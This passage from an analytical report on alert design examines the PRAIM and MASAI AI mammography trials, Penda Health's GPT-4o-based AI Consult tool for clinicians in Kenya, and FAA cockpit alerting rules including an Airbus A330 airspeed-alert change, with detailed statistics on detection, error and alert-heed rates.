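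The safety net found about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown, a positive predictive value of 9% among women the radiologist had just cleared. Alerts were rare, at about one for every 117 women in the group, and radiologists changed their verdict after nearly half of them. The prescribers in Alabama, who saw allergy alerts far more often, overrode nearly all of them. The two settings differ in many other ways, but PRAIM shows that professionals will take alerts seriously if they are rare and contradict a judgement they have just made.

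A case with a changed verdict still had to go to the consensus conference before any recall, and the conference recalled about half of the women. Of the 541 recalled, 337 did not have cancer, so the alerts led to about five unnecessary recalls for every three cancers found. Across all recalls in the AI group, there were nearly six unnecessary recalls for every cancer found.

Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations and 30 seconds on those where the software was uncertain. If the alert caused the whole difference, 2,233 alerts added about 43 hours of reading time, or 13 minutes per cancer found. This estimate is rough because it uses medians and leaves out the consensus conferences, but the added time seems small for the number of cancers found.

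Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably an overstatement, because the second radiologist may have caught some of them. In such cases, correcting one radiologist's mistake doesn't change what happens to the woman. In Leibig and colleagues' data, a single radiologist missed about 13% of the cancers that two found together, and the safety net improved detection by catching some of those.

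Disagreements can also go directly to the consensus conference. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which software acted as an independent third reader. Any examination above a set risk score went to the conference, even if neither radiologist had selected it. A radiologist who had cleared the images therefore could not dismiss the software's disagreement alone, whereas radiologists in PRAIM did so 1,156 times. The drawback is that the conference has to review more cases.

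### Whether the alerts explain the higher detection rate

After statistical adjustment, radiologists in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The higher detection rate did not come from recalling more women.

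Before adjustment, the detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group's recall rate was higher, at 44.5 against 38.4. Radiologists had chosen which viewer to use for each examination, and some chose after seeing the "normal" tag in the worklist. They often read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to the usual one for the rest, which had better tools for difficult images and made it easier to share annotations at the consensus conference. As a result, 59% of the AI group's examinations had a "normal" tag, compared with 53% of the control group's, so the control group contained more of the women likely to have cancer.

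Eisemann and colleagues discovered this habit while collecting data and had to change their planned analysis. The new analysis adjusts for the "normal" tag and for which radiologists read the images, and gives most weight to radiologists who often used both viewers. The adjustment lowers the AI group's recall rate, probably because the radiologists who used Vara's viewer most also tended to recall more women. The tag cannot explain the decrease, since the AI group had more healthy-looking images.

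The researchers checked the method with a placebo analysis, where the correct estimate was zero. They got 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the bias could still be more than half the measured gain. Several other checks gave nearly the same result as the main analysis, but they can't replace random assignment.

Even if the viewer did cause the gain, the safety net's share of it is unclear, because everyone who used the viewer also saw the "normal" tags. The 204 safety-net cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0, so the safety net could account for most of the gain. Eisemann and colleagues also ran the analysis with every tagged examination treated as normal, discarding any cancers radiologists had found there. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, so nearly all of the gain came from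 untagged examinations.

The safety net could explain that result, but radiologists may also have found more cancers because they read untagged images more carefully. Radiologists in the AI group found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 untagged examinations, compared with 6.4 per 1,000 in the whole group. A missing tag therefore more than doubles the chance that an examination contains a detectable cancer, and radiologists know the tag is missing before they read the images. To separate the two effects, a study would have to give some radiologists the safety net without the tags.

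### The "normal" tag and false reassurance

The tag is an unprompted message that the software has checked the examination and found it clearly unsuspicious. Unlike a status signal, it includes a verdict. It also appears before the radiologist reads the examination, so the safety net protects the radiologist from bias caused by the software's suspicious findings, but not from bias caused by the tag.

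Radiologists may look less carefully at tagged images and miss cancers they would otherwise have found. In the version Leibig and colleagues describe, the viewing software also fills in a normal report for tagged examinations, so agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit *automation bias*, people's tendency to go along with a computer's suggestion. They see this as a possible benefit, because radiologists might recall fewer healthy women. But the same bias would also make radiologists less inclined to recall the few tagged women who have cancer.

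Radiologists read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those where the software was uncertain. This doesn't prove that the tag saved time or that radiologists were careless, because clearly normal images are easier to read anyway. The study could not measure reading times in the control group, so there is no figure for how quickly radiologists read the same kind of image without the tag.

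Radiologists in the AI group sent 8,032 tagged examinations to the consensus conference and found 20 cancers among them. The software missed these cancers, but it didn't falsely reassure the radiologists, who overruled the tag. Any false reassurance would be among the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, and screening results can't reveal those.

The control group gives some indirect evidence, because the software rated its examinations too and 107,164 of them qualified for a tag. Radiologists found 25 cancers among these, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36 cancers instead of 20. False reassurance would produce such a shortfall, but chance could just about explain it. Radiologists may also have moved some worrying cases to the usual viewer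 before reporting them, which would shift cancers into the control group.

Other figures also suggest that the tag did not falsely reassure radiologists. They sent 5.2% of tagged examinations to the consensus conference in the AI group and 5.1% of the equivalent ones in the control group. They also recalled slightly more of these women in the AI group, 1.2% against 1.1%. If the tag had made radiologists much less vigilant, both rates should have been lower in the AI group. Most radiologists read examinations in both groups, but in different proportions, and they chose which viewer to use, so this comparison is no more reliable than the one for cancers.

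The tag could save much more time if nobody read the tagged examinations. In PRAIM, this would have cut reading by 57%. Screening in the AI group would have missed the 20 cancers, about one per 13,000 women screened, and avoided 1,905 recalls, or 95 for each cancer missed. Some programmes might accept that trade-off, but the software would then be making the decision instead of advising on it.

### A Swedish trial that showed the score first

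The Swedish MASAI trial took nearly the opposite approach. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

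In MASAI, radiologists could see the score from the start, in the worklist and next to the images. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious regions, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. Unlike the safety net, the program offered the marks whether or not the radiologist had already found the problem.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists and call the intended effect a "beneficial bias". Knowing that cancer is rare among women with low scores should help radiologists avoid unnecessary recalls, and knowing that it is more common among women with high scores should help them miss fewer cancers. Radiologists still used their own judgment, recalling only 38.9% of women in the top 1% of risk, although they were instructed to recall all of these women unless the finding was obviously false.

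Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29% (9% to 51%). The false-positive rates were almost the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group because most examinations needed only one reader. In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every examination, so any time saved came from reading each one faster.

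In the first 80,000 women, the increase in detection had been 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have come to trust the program more as they saw the results for women they had recalled. That would be the opposite of alert fatigue, since good advice would make people more willing to heed later advice. The difference between 20% and 29% could also be due to chance.

Another advantage of scoring every examination is that a missing score shows that the software failed. This happened on 342 examinations in MASAI, and those women got the usual reading. In PRAIM, an examination the software failed to process could look the same as one it was uncertain about, unless the viewer marked failures separately.

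The 29% gain in MASAI and the 17.6% gain in PRAIM don't establish that showing the score first works better, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and each study compared its own design with no AI. The software also differed, as did the women's ages and the usual recall rates, which were about 2% in Sweden and 4% in Germany. MASAI changed the number of readers as well as the information they saw, while PRAIM combined the safety net with the tag. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against using even its own pooled result from MASAI and two other prospective trials, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. A fair test would use the same software for two randomly chosen groups of women and vary only whether radiologists saw its verdict before or after entering their own.

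### Cancers that appeared between screenings

The best check on what screening missed is the number of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that MASAI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers set in advance, but does not show that interval cancers became rarer. It is also good evidence that low scores and single reading did not cause widespread false reassurance.

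PRAIM has no such evidence yet. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine interval cancers after two to three years. The University of Lübeck's project page, *Eine PRospektive, multizentrische Beobachtungsstudie eines integrierten AI-Systems mit Live-Monitoring*, lists the study as completed in April 2025 and the 2025 paper as its only publication. Results on interval cancers don't seem to have appeared elsewhere.

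These results would help show how much the extra detection is worth. More than half of the adjusted increase in PRAIM was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. The safety net was credited with finding 204 cancers, 61 of them ductal carcinoma in situ. Finding the early growths that would have become dangerous should reduce later cancers, but some would never have caused harm, and those women were treated unnecessarily.

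Follow-up would also show whether radiologists were right to reject 1,156 alerts. If 2% of those women had cancer, the safety net flagged about 23 cancers that a radiologist then dismissed, although the second radiologist may have caught some of them. If almost none of the women had cancer, the rejections spared many healthy women a recall.

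## AI Consult: a language model that checks clinicians' notes in Kenya

The mammography safety net has a great advantage because the radiologist answers the same question about every woman. A primary care clinician might see a feverish baby, a pregnant woman and a man with chest pain within half an hour, and can make mistakes in the questions, tests, diagnosis or treatment. AI Consult is meant as a safety net for all of these. It sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, and shows a warning if the model finds a serious problem.

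Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult for its clinical officers, who treat patients independently after three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes earlier, rule-based reminders for common conditions that Penda added to its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Together with other quality work, the reminders raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered few conditions. A language model can comment on anything in the notes, so the difficulty is deciding when it should stay silent.

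### Version 1: advice only on request

In February 2024, Penda gave clinicians a button that sent their notes to the model and returned written feedback. Korom and colleagues put its use at about 60% of visits, but logged use was lower for most of that year. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months and averaged 21.7%. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, report that seven of the 16 clinics had passed 60% by September. The 60% figure may therefore describe a later month or the clinics that used the button most.

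Clinicians used the button mainly for difficult cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is sensible if they can tell which cases are difficult, but a clinician who mistakes a heart defect for a cold sees no reason to ask. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfidence leads people to underuse tools they have to choose to consult.

A panel of physicians working for Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked the model for advice. The panel judged that the model had offered new diagnostic insight in 94% of them, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%.

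The panel also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 replies (7.8%), of which 37 raised major safety concerns. Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115. The advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits, which is fewer than two for each visit in which a clinician adopted a potentially harmful recommendation. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

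Penda's earlier audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in the 99 cases the auditors could score was about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. If the auditors would have objected only to major concerns, which affected 2.5% of replies, the chance would be about 8%.

### Version 2: a check on every visit

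In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. Each time a clinician finishes part of the record and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem, and the clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing but can still leave the plan as it is.

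OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis didn't account for the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency.

Penda first ran the check only when the clinician sent the patient on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. But if the check runs too early, the model comments on half-written notes. Penda settled on running it whenever the clinician moves on from one of five fields: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines.

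Testing revealed a bug in this rule. If a red alert about the previous field appeared while a clinician was typing the clinical notes, the clinician had to click outside the notes to acknowledge it. The software treated that click as finishing the notes and sent the half-written text to the model. The model could then return another red alert about what was missing, and acknowledging that alert could restart the cycle. Engineers fixed the loop by no longer counting an acknowledgement as leaving the field.

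Setting the thresholds was also harder than in mammography, where the designers could pick a cut-off score. Penda had to describe each colour in the prompt, the standing instructions to the model, and add examples of cases that warranted it. One example made missing vital signs a red alert, because a clinician can't choose tests or a diagnosis sensibly without them. In early tests, the model also returned red for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but satisfying them all would have changed how clinicians wrote notes too drastically, so Penda relaxed the standard. The model also raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Those were nuisance alerts, because the readings were missing but nobody intended to take them.

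The first design had only the red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell for suggestions that were worth making but didn't justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing kept waiting in case an alert was coming, which used up some of the time that silence was supposed to save.

The tick solves this only if it arrives promptly. In the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that replies had become much slower because so many clinics were sending requests at once. Engineers then brought the average response time below three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer before answering, because good advice is of little use after the patient has gone to the pharmacy.

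### The 2025 study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their table adds up to 39,579. The difference seems to come from two swapped digits and doesn't affect the results. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

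| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and a negative figure means more errors with AI Consult. From March, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the share of visits in which the physicians found a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%.

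In the first month, the effect on diagnosis and treatment was small enough to be due to chance. Managers tracked the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red, which they called "left in red". If a clinician changes the plan after an alert, the software checks it again, and the colour should improve. A visit left in red means the clinician didn't see the alert, didn't read it or chose not to act on it. The measure is more informative than an override log because it depends on what the clinician wrote after the alert, not on which button they pressed to dismiss it.

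Penda also ran AI Consult in shadow mode for clinicians without the tool, logging the colours they would have seen, so it could calculate the same measure for them. At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the alerts were making hardly any difference. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool at each clinic, coached individual clinicians, and told each of them how their left-in-red rate ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the group without the tool.

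Korom and colleagues credit much of the improvement to this campaign, but Penda also fixed the slow replies and revised the prompt during the first month. Early on, some red alerts didn't appear reliably. So some of the later gain must come from a better product, and the study can't separate that from the effect of the coaching.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. In the log, the share of visits in which the first check in any category came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45% to 50% in the shadow-mode group. Without that comparison, a more lenient prompt or a run of easier patients could have explained the fall.

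It is less clear what the clinicians learned. The model receives only the notes, so a clinician can avoid a red alert by treating patients better or by describing the same treatment more fully. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the visits, its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while the physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. They acknowledge that clinicians may have been adapting their notes to a language model's criteria. Ranking clinicians by left-in-red rates would encourage this and pressure those who were right to ignore an alert. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

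OpenAI had a stake in the result. It paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Several authors work for OpenAI, and most of the others work for Penda. The blinding makes it hard to see how either company could have biased the individual ratings, but an independent trial was clearly desirable.

### How much a green tick rules out

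A clinician who sees the tick knows that the model has checked the notes and found no concerns. The physicians' ratings show how much reassurance this gives. The table shows how often they found an error in a category for each final colour the model gave that category, including colours that clinicians in the shadow-mode group never saw.

| Final colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
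|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |

A green tick for treatment means the chance of an error is about a third, rather than about a half, so a clinician who read the tick as approval would still be wrong about a third of the time. For tests, the colour gave no information about the chance of an error.

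The true figures may be somewhat better. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would by chance, so some of the errors found in visits with green ticks are debatable. Such random disagreement also makes the differences between the colours look smaller than they are.

In three of Penda's patient safety reports from the AI group, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and another had a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician overlooked. The model also can't warn about something that nobody wrote down. Korom and colleagues found three reports across the two groups in which the model lacked the information it needed because details were missing or the visit was interrupted.

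In other cases the model found the problem but the patient still died. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died during the first month, after several red alerts had recommended oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the shadow-mode group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the model logged red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Shadow mode hides alerts from clinicians, which is an uncomfortable consequence of using it for a comparison group.

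### Is this a quiet system?

OpenAI describes AI Consult as a safety net that "activates only when there might be an error". By the end of the study, it still gave a red result on its first check of at least one category in 35% of visits. At that rate, a clinician seeing five patients an hour would get a pop-up about every half hour, or more often if some visits produced several. By comparison, radiologists in the German mammography study saw one alert for every 117 women.

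The system looks quieter when measured per check instead of per visit. The AI group received 155,450 responses, or between seven and eight per visit, and most of these must have been ticks or bells, because clinicians could not have done their work otherwise. AI Consult shows clinicians less than software that displayed a paragraph of advice each time would, but more than the mammography system does.

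That isn't necessarily a fault. Alerts about rare problems are mostly false, but the physicians found treatment errors in about half of Penda's visits, so an alert has a good chance of being right. Of the visits left in red for treatment, 68% contained a treatment error. A system that interrupted in only 1% of visits would have left nearly all of the mistakes unflagged.

AI Consult may even be too quiet. More than half of the visits that ended with a yellow alert for treatment contained an error, and clinicians were free to ignore these alerts. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate recommended checking his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said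 she would have missed it on any other day. She also said the advice helps about half the time and is seldom wrong the rest of the time, so many of the alerts are a nuisance.

The alerts made visits longer. The typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the other, and the gap was widest in visits with many checks. At 3.4 extra minutes per visit, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although they also avoided errors in diagnosis and history-taking in that time. These delays matter when the waiting room is full. In the survey at the end of the study, clinicians complained of alert fatigue and of recommendations that kept changing, but all 36 respondents with access to AI Consult said it improved their care.

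### The randomised trial

A trial that mainly measured patient outcomes began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The results appeared in June 2026. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

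The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. Before adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI Consult. After adjustment, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

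Adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. For example, a tool could cut failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, yet the group with the tool could have a higher overall failure rate if more of its patients came from the clinic with much sicker patients.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
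| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

A tool can help at both clinics and still look harmful in the combined totals if most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic where failures are common. This could easily have happened in the trial, because the split between patients treated with and without AI Consult differed greatly by clinic. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 24 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The statistical model accounts for differences between clinics, and also for differences between officers, so that one busy officer with unusually many failures can't dominate the result.

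The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is uncertain, with an interval running from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, but didn't mention that the AI group had slightly more failures in the raw count.

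The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers planned for a fall from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that prevented about one treatment error in eight when managers strongly encouraged its use. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. Many primary care patients will also recover whatever the clinician does. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another co-author, gives this as a reason why even clearly better reasoning may barely change outcomes.

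The control group may also have been unusually good. Every officer who worked at Penda in 2024 had access to version 1, and some of the controls had probably used version 2 until a few days before the trial. If clinicians retained what they learned from the alerts, this earlier use would shrink the difference between the groups.

The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the AI group's notes better for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better note doesn't always mean better care. The researchers found no clear improvement in the specific decisions they examined, such as whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the alerts added much less time than in the earlier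 study, possibly because officers did less in response to them.

### A thousand red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. It rated the advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases and was neutral about the rest.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Even if those included every case in which officers followed the advice fully, they must also have included about two-thirds of the other cases.

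This is nearly the opposite of what happened with drug warnings, where reviewers in most studies sided with the doctors who overrode them. If AI Consult's red alerts are mostly sound, it would gain little from removing useless alerts, which is the obvious remedy for drug warnings. The weak point seems to be the heed rate, the factor a in the decision rule. The trial added no coaching or incentives, so conditions were closer to the first month of the 2025 study, when the alerts had little effect.

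The panel may have judged the officers too harshly because it worked from the records. The officer had examined the patient and might have had a good reason that wasn't in the notes. Advice could also be "safe and appropriate" without being useful enough to justify a pop-up, such as advice to record a fuller history.

### No comparison with an adviser that always comments

Both studies compared AI Consult with no AI at all. Neither included a group that saw the model's comments on every visit, so they can't show whether the traffic light works better than constant advice. Comparing version 2 with version 1 can't settle this either, because version 1 ran only when clinicians requested it, and Penda also changed the prompt, display and staff training between versions.

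In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that commented on every case. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received the model's comments and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

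The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, despite instructions to be concise. About 53% of the recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed 34% of all recommendations and chose only slightly better than chance, since 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer and 35% moved it further away. If health workers can't reliably tell good advice from bad, their freedom to ignore bad advice is a weak reason to show them every recommendation.

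The physicians found no error in 36% of the original plans, so a perfectly selective adviser could have stayed silent on those. But the study compared each worker's plan before and after the advice, and no group received advice on only some cases, so it can't show how selective advice compares with constant advice. Comparing its results with the Kenyan ones wouldn't show this either, because this study's health workers had less training than clinical officers and knew that their plans would not determine the patient's treatment.

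It does cast doubt on how the Kenyan studies measured quality. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement from the model's advice. Academic doctors who read the notes from 59 selected cases saw a clear improvement, with the share of plans containing errors falling by 16 percentage points after revision. For the same 59 patients, the physicians on site saw a drop of less than 4 points, which could be chance. Penda's error rates and the trial's ratings of notes both come from people who never met the patient, so they may overstate the tool's benefit in the same way. The health workers said that the model helped them give better care in 95% of cases, despite the little or no improvement seen by the examining physicians, so the unanimous approval in Penda's survey is weaker evidence that the tool improves care.

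Penda could run the missing comparison without building much, because the model already returns a reason and a suggested action with each traffic-light colour. It could test the design directly by randomly assigning clinicians to see either all three or only the colour.

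## Rules for when an airliner's cockpit should raise an alert

AI Consult shows a green tick when it finds nothing wrong, but an airliner's cockpit mostly keeps its warning lights off and its alarms quiet while everything works normally. Pilots call this convention the "dark cockpit". Any light or sound therefore means that something needs attention. Two pilots could not keep up with regular reports that every pump, generator and sensor on board was working.

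Section 25.1322 of the US federal aviation regulations governs alerts in modern airliner cockpits. The current text, given in FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), took effect in January 2011 and replaced a 1977 rule written for panels of coloured lights. FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), an advisory circular, explains one way for manufacturers to comply, though they may propose others. The rule mainly covers designs submitted for approval after it took effect, so older models can follow older standards. EASA's *CRD to NPA 2009-12* (2011) describes the proposed European rule as fully harmonised with the American one.

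### Which conditions deserve an alert

Under the circular, a condition should raise an alert only if the pilots need to know about it to make a decision or respond. If one of several sensors measuring the same thing fails, they may not need to know, because the others still supply the reading. They do need to know if the aircraft has only one such sensor and it fails. The allergy software in Alabama used a much cruder rule, alerting on any match between a drug and a list, whatever the consequences.

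The rule then ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know and act.

| Level | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Less urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the pilots through at least two senses, usually with a light and a sound. Advisories normally appear only on a display that the pilots check regularly, and they should not be green, because green usually means that a system is normal. The most urgent warnings, such as those about terrain ahead, have their own sound or spoken message, such as "Pull up". Only one alert should normally sound at a time, and a more urgent alert can interrupt a less urgent one. The FAA advises against starting a spoken message with "don't", because a pilot who missed that word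 would hear the opposite instruction.

One fault can set off many alerts. When an engine shuts down, it also stops driving its generator and hydraulic pump, so the circular describes a single "engine shutdown" message that replaces the separate ones. Merging messages can also keep pilots from following the wrong checklist. Losing two hydraulic systems requires a different procedure from losing one, so the aircraft should show one message for the double failure instead of two single-failure messages.

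The FAA also keeps the meaning of alert colours consistent. Airbus wanted an exception for red failure flags, which show that a reading on a main display is unavailable, because some failures need an immediate response only in certain situations. The FAA refused in the notice that adopted the rule, also titled *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), arguing that pilots would respond more slowly to red flags if only some of them were urgent.

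### An airspeed alert that stops at 80 knots

The FAA recommends suppressing an alert when it contains no information the pilots need, when one broader message can replace several, or when the alert could endanger the aircraft by distracting the pilots or prompting them to act. A recent change to the Airbus A330 is an example of the third case during takeoff.

On the night of 18 July 2018, an A330 took off from Brisbane with covers still on its three pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Aircraft parked at Brisbane use the covers because wasps can block an uncovered probe in about 20 minutes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Alerts and guidance for unreliable airspeed indications on take-off* (2025), red flags replaced the airspeed on the pilots' displays early in the takeoff, but the pilots did not respond until the aircraft was going too fast to stop safely.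 They continued the takeoff and returned to Brisbane without valid airspeed readings, and nobody was hurt.

The flags had appeared without a sound. ATSB (2022) identified this as a safety issue because other critical failures on the A330 trigger both a visual and an audible alert. The circular recommends adding a sound or vibration to a failure flag if the crew must know of the failure immediately, but the A330 first gained approval in 1993, long before the circular existed.

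In April 2025, Airbus published a modification for the A330-900, with other versions to follow. The modified system compares each measured airspeed with the aircraft's speed over the ground and stops using any source that differs by more than 30 knots. If this happens below 80 knots, the pilots immediately get a caution light, a chime and an amber message. Above 80 knots, the system holds the alert back. If several sources are wrong, the pilots get the alert when the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet. If only one is wrong, a message appears either at liftoff or at 1,500 feet, depending on the aircraft's equipment.

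At low speed during takeoff, the pilots can stop. At high speed, stopping may be more dangerous than taking off with a faulty airspeed reading, and a sudden chime might prompt a pilot to try to stop. ATSB's *Instruction and guidance for unreliable airspeed on take-off* notes that Airbus stresses detecting the problem and acting before 100 knots, but that it gives no guidance on what to decide after that. In the decision rule q × a × L > c, the harm from interrupting, c, rises steeply within a few seconds as the aircraft accelerates.

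The new alert should work well for a case like Brisbane. Covered probes read close to zero, so the 30-knot difference should appear once the aircraft passes about 30 knots. An airliner takes roughly 12 seconds to accelerate from there to 80 knots, which gives the pilots time to react. A partly blocked probe is harder to catch. In still air, a probe that reads 20% low is only 16 knots off at 80 knots, and the error doesn't reach the 30-knot limit until 150 knots, when the alert is already inhibited. A lower limit would catch more of these faults but would probably cause false alarms, because a strong headwind also makes airspeed and groundspeed differ. Pilots therefore still have to check their airspeed displays.

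The inhibit also delays the message that the flight-control computers have switched to a backup mode, which they do immediately if several airspeed sources are wrong. According to the ATSB's final report on the Brisbane flight, this mode removes most of the usual protections and replaces the one against stalling with a stall warning. If the switch happens above 80 knots, the message doesn't appear until 1,500 feet. The circular requires manufacturers to document tests and analyses showing that such delays don't harm safety.

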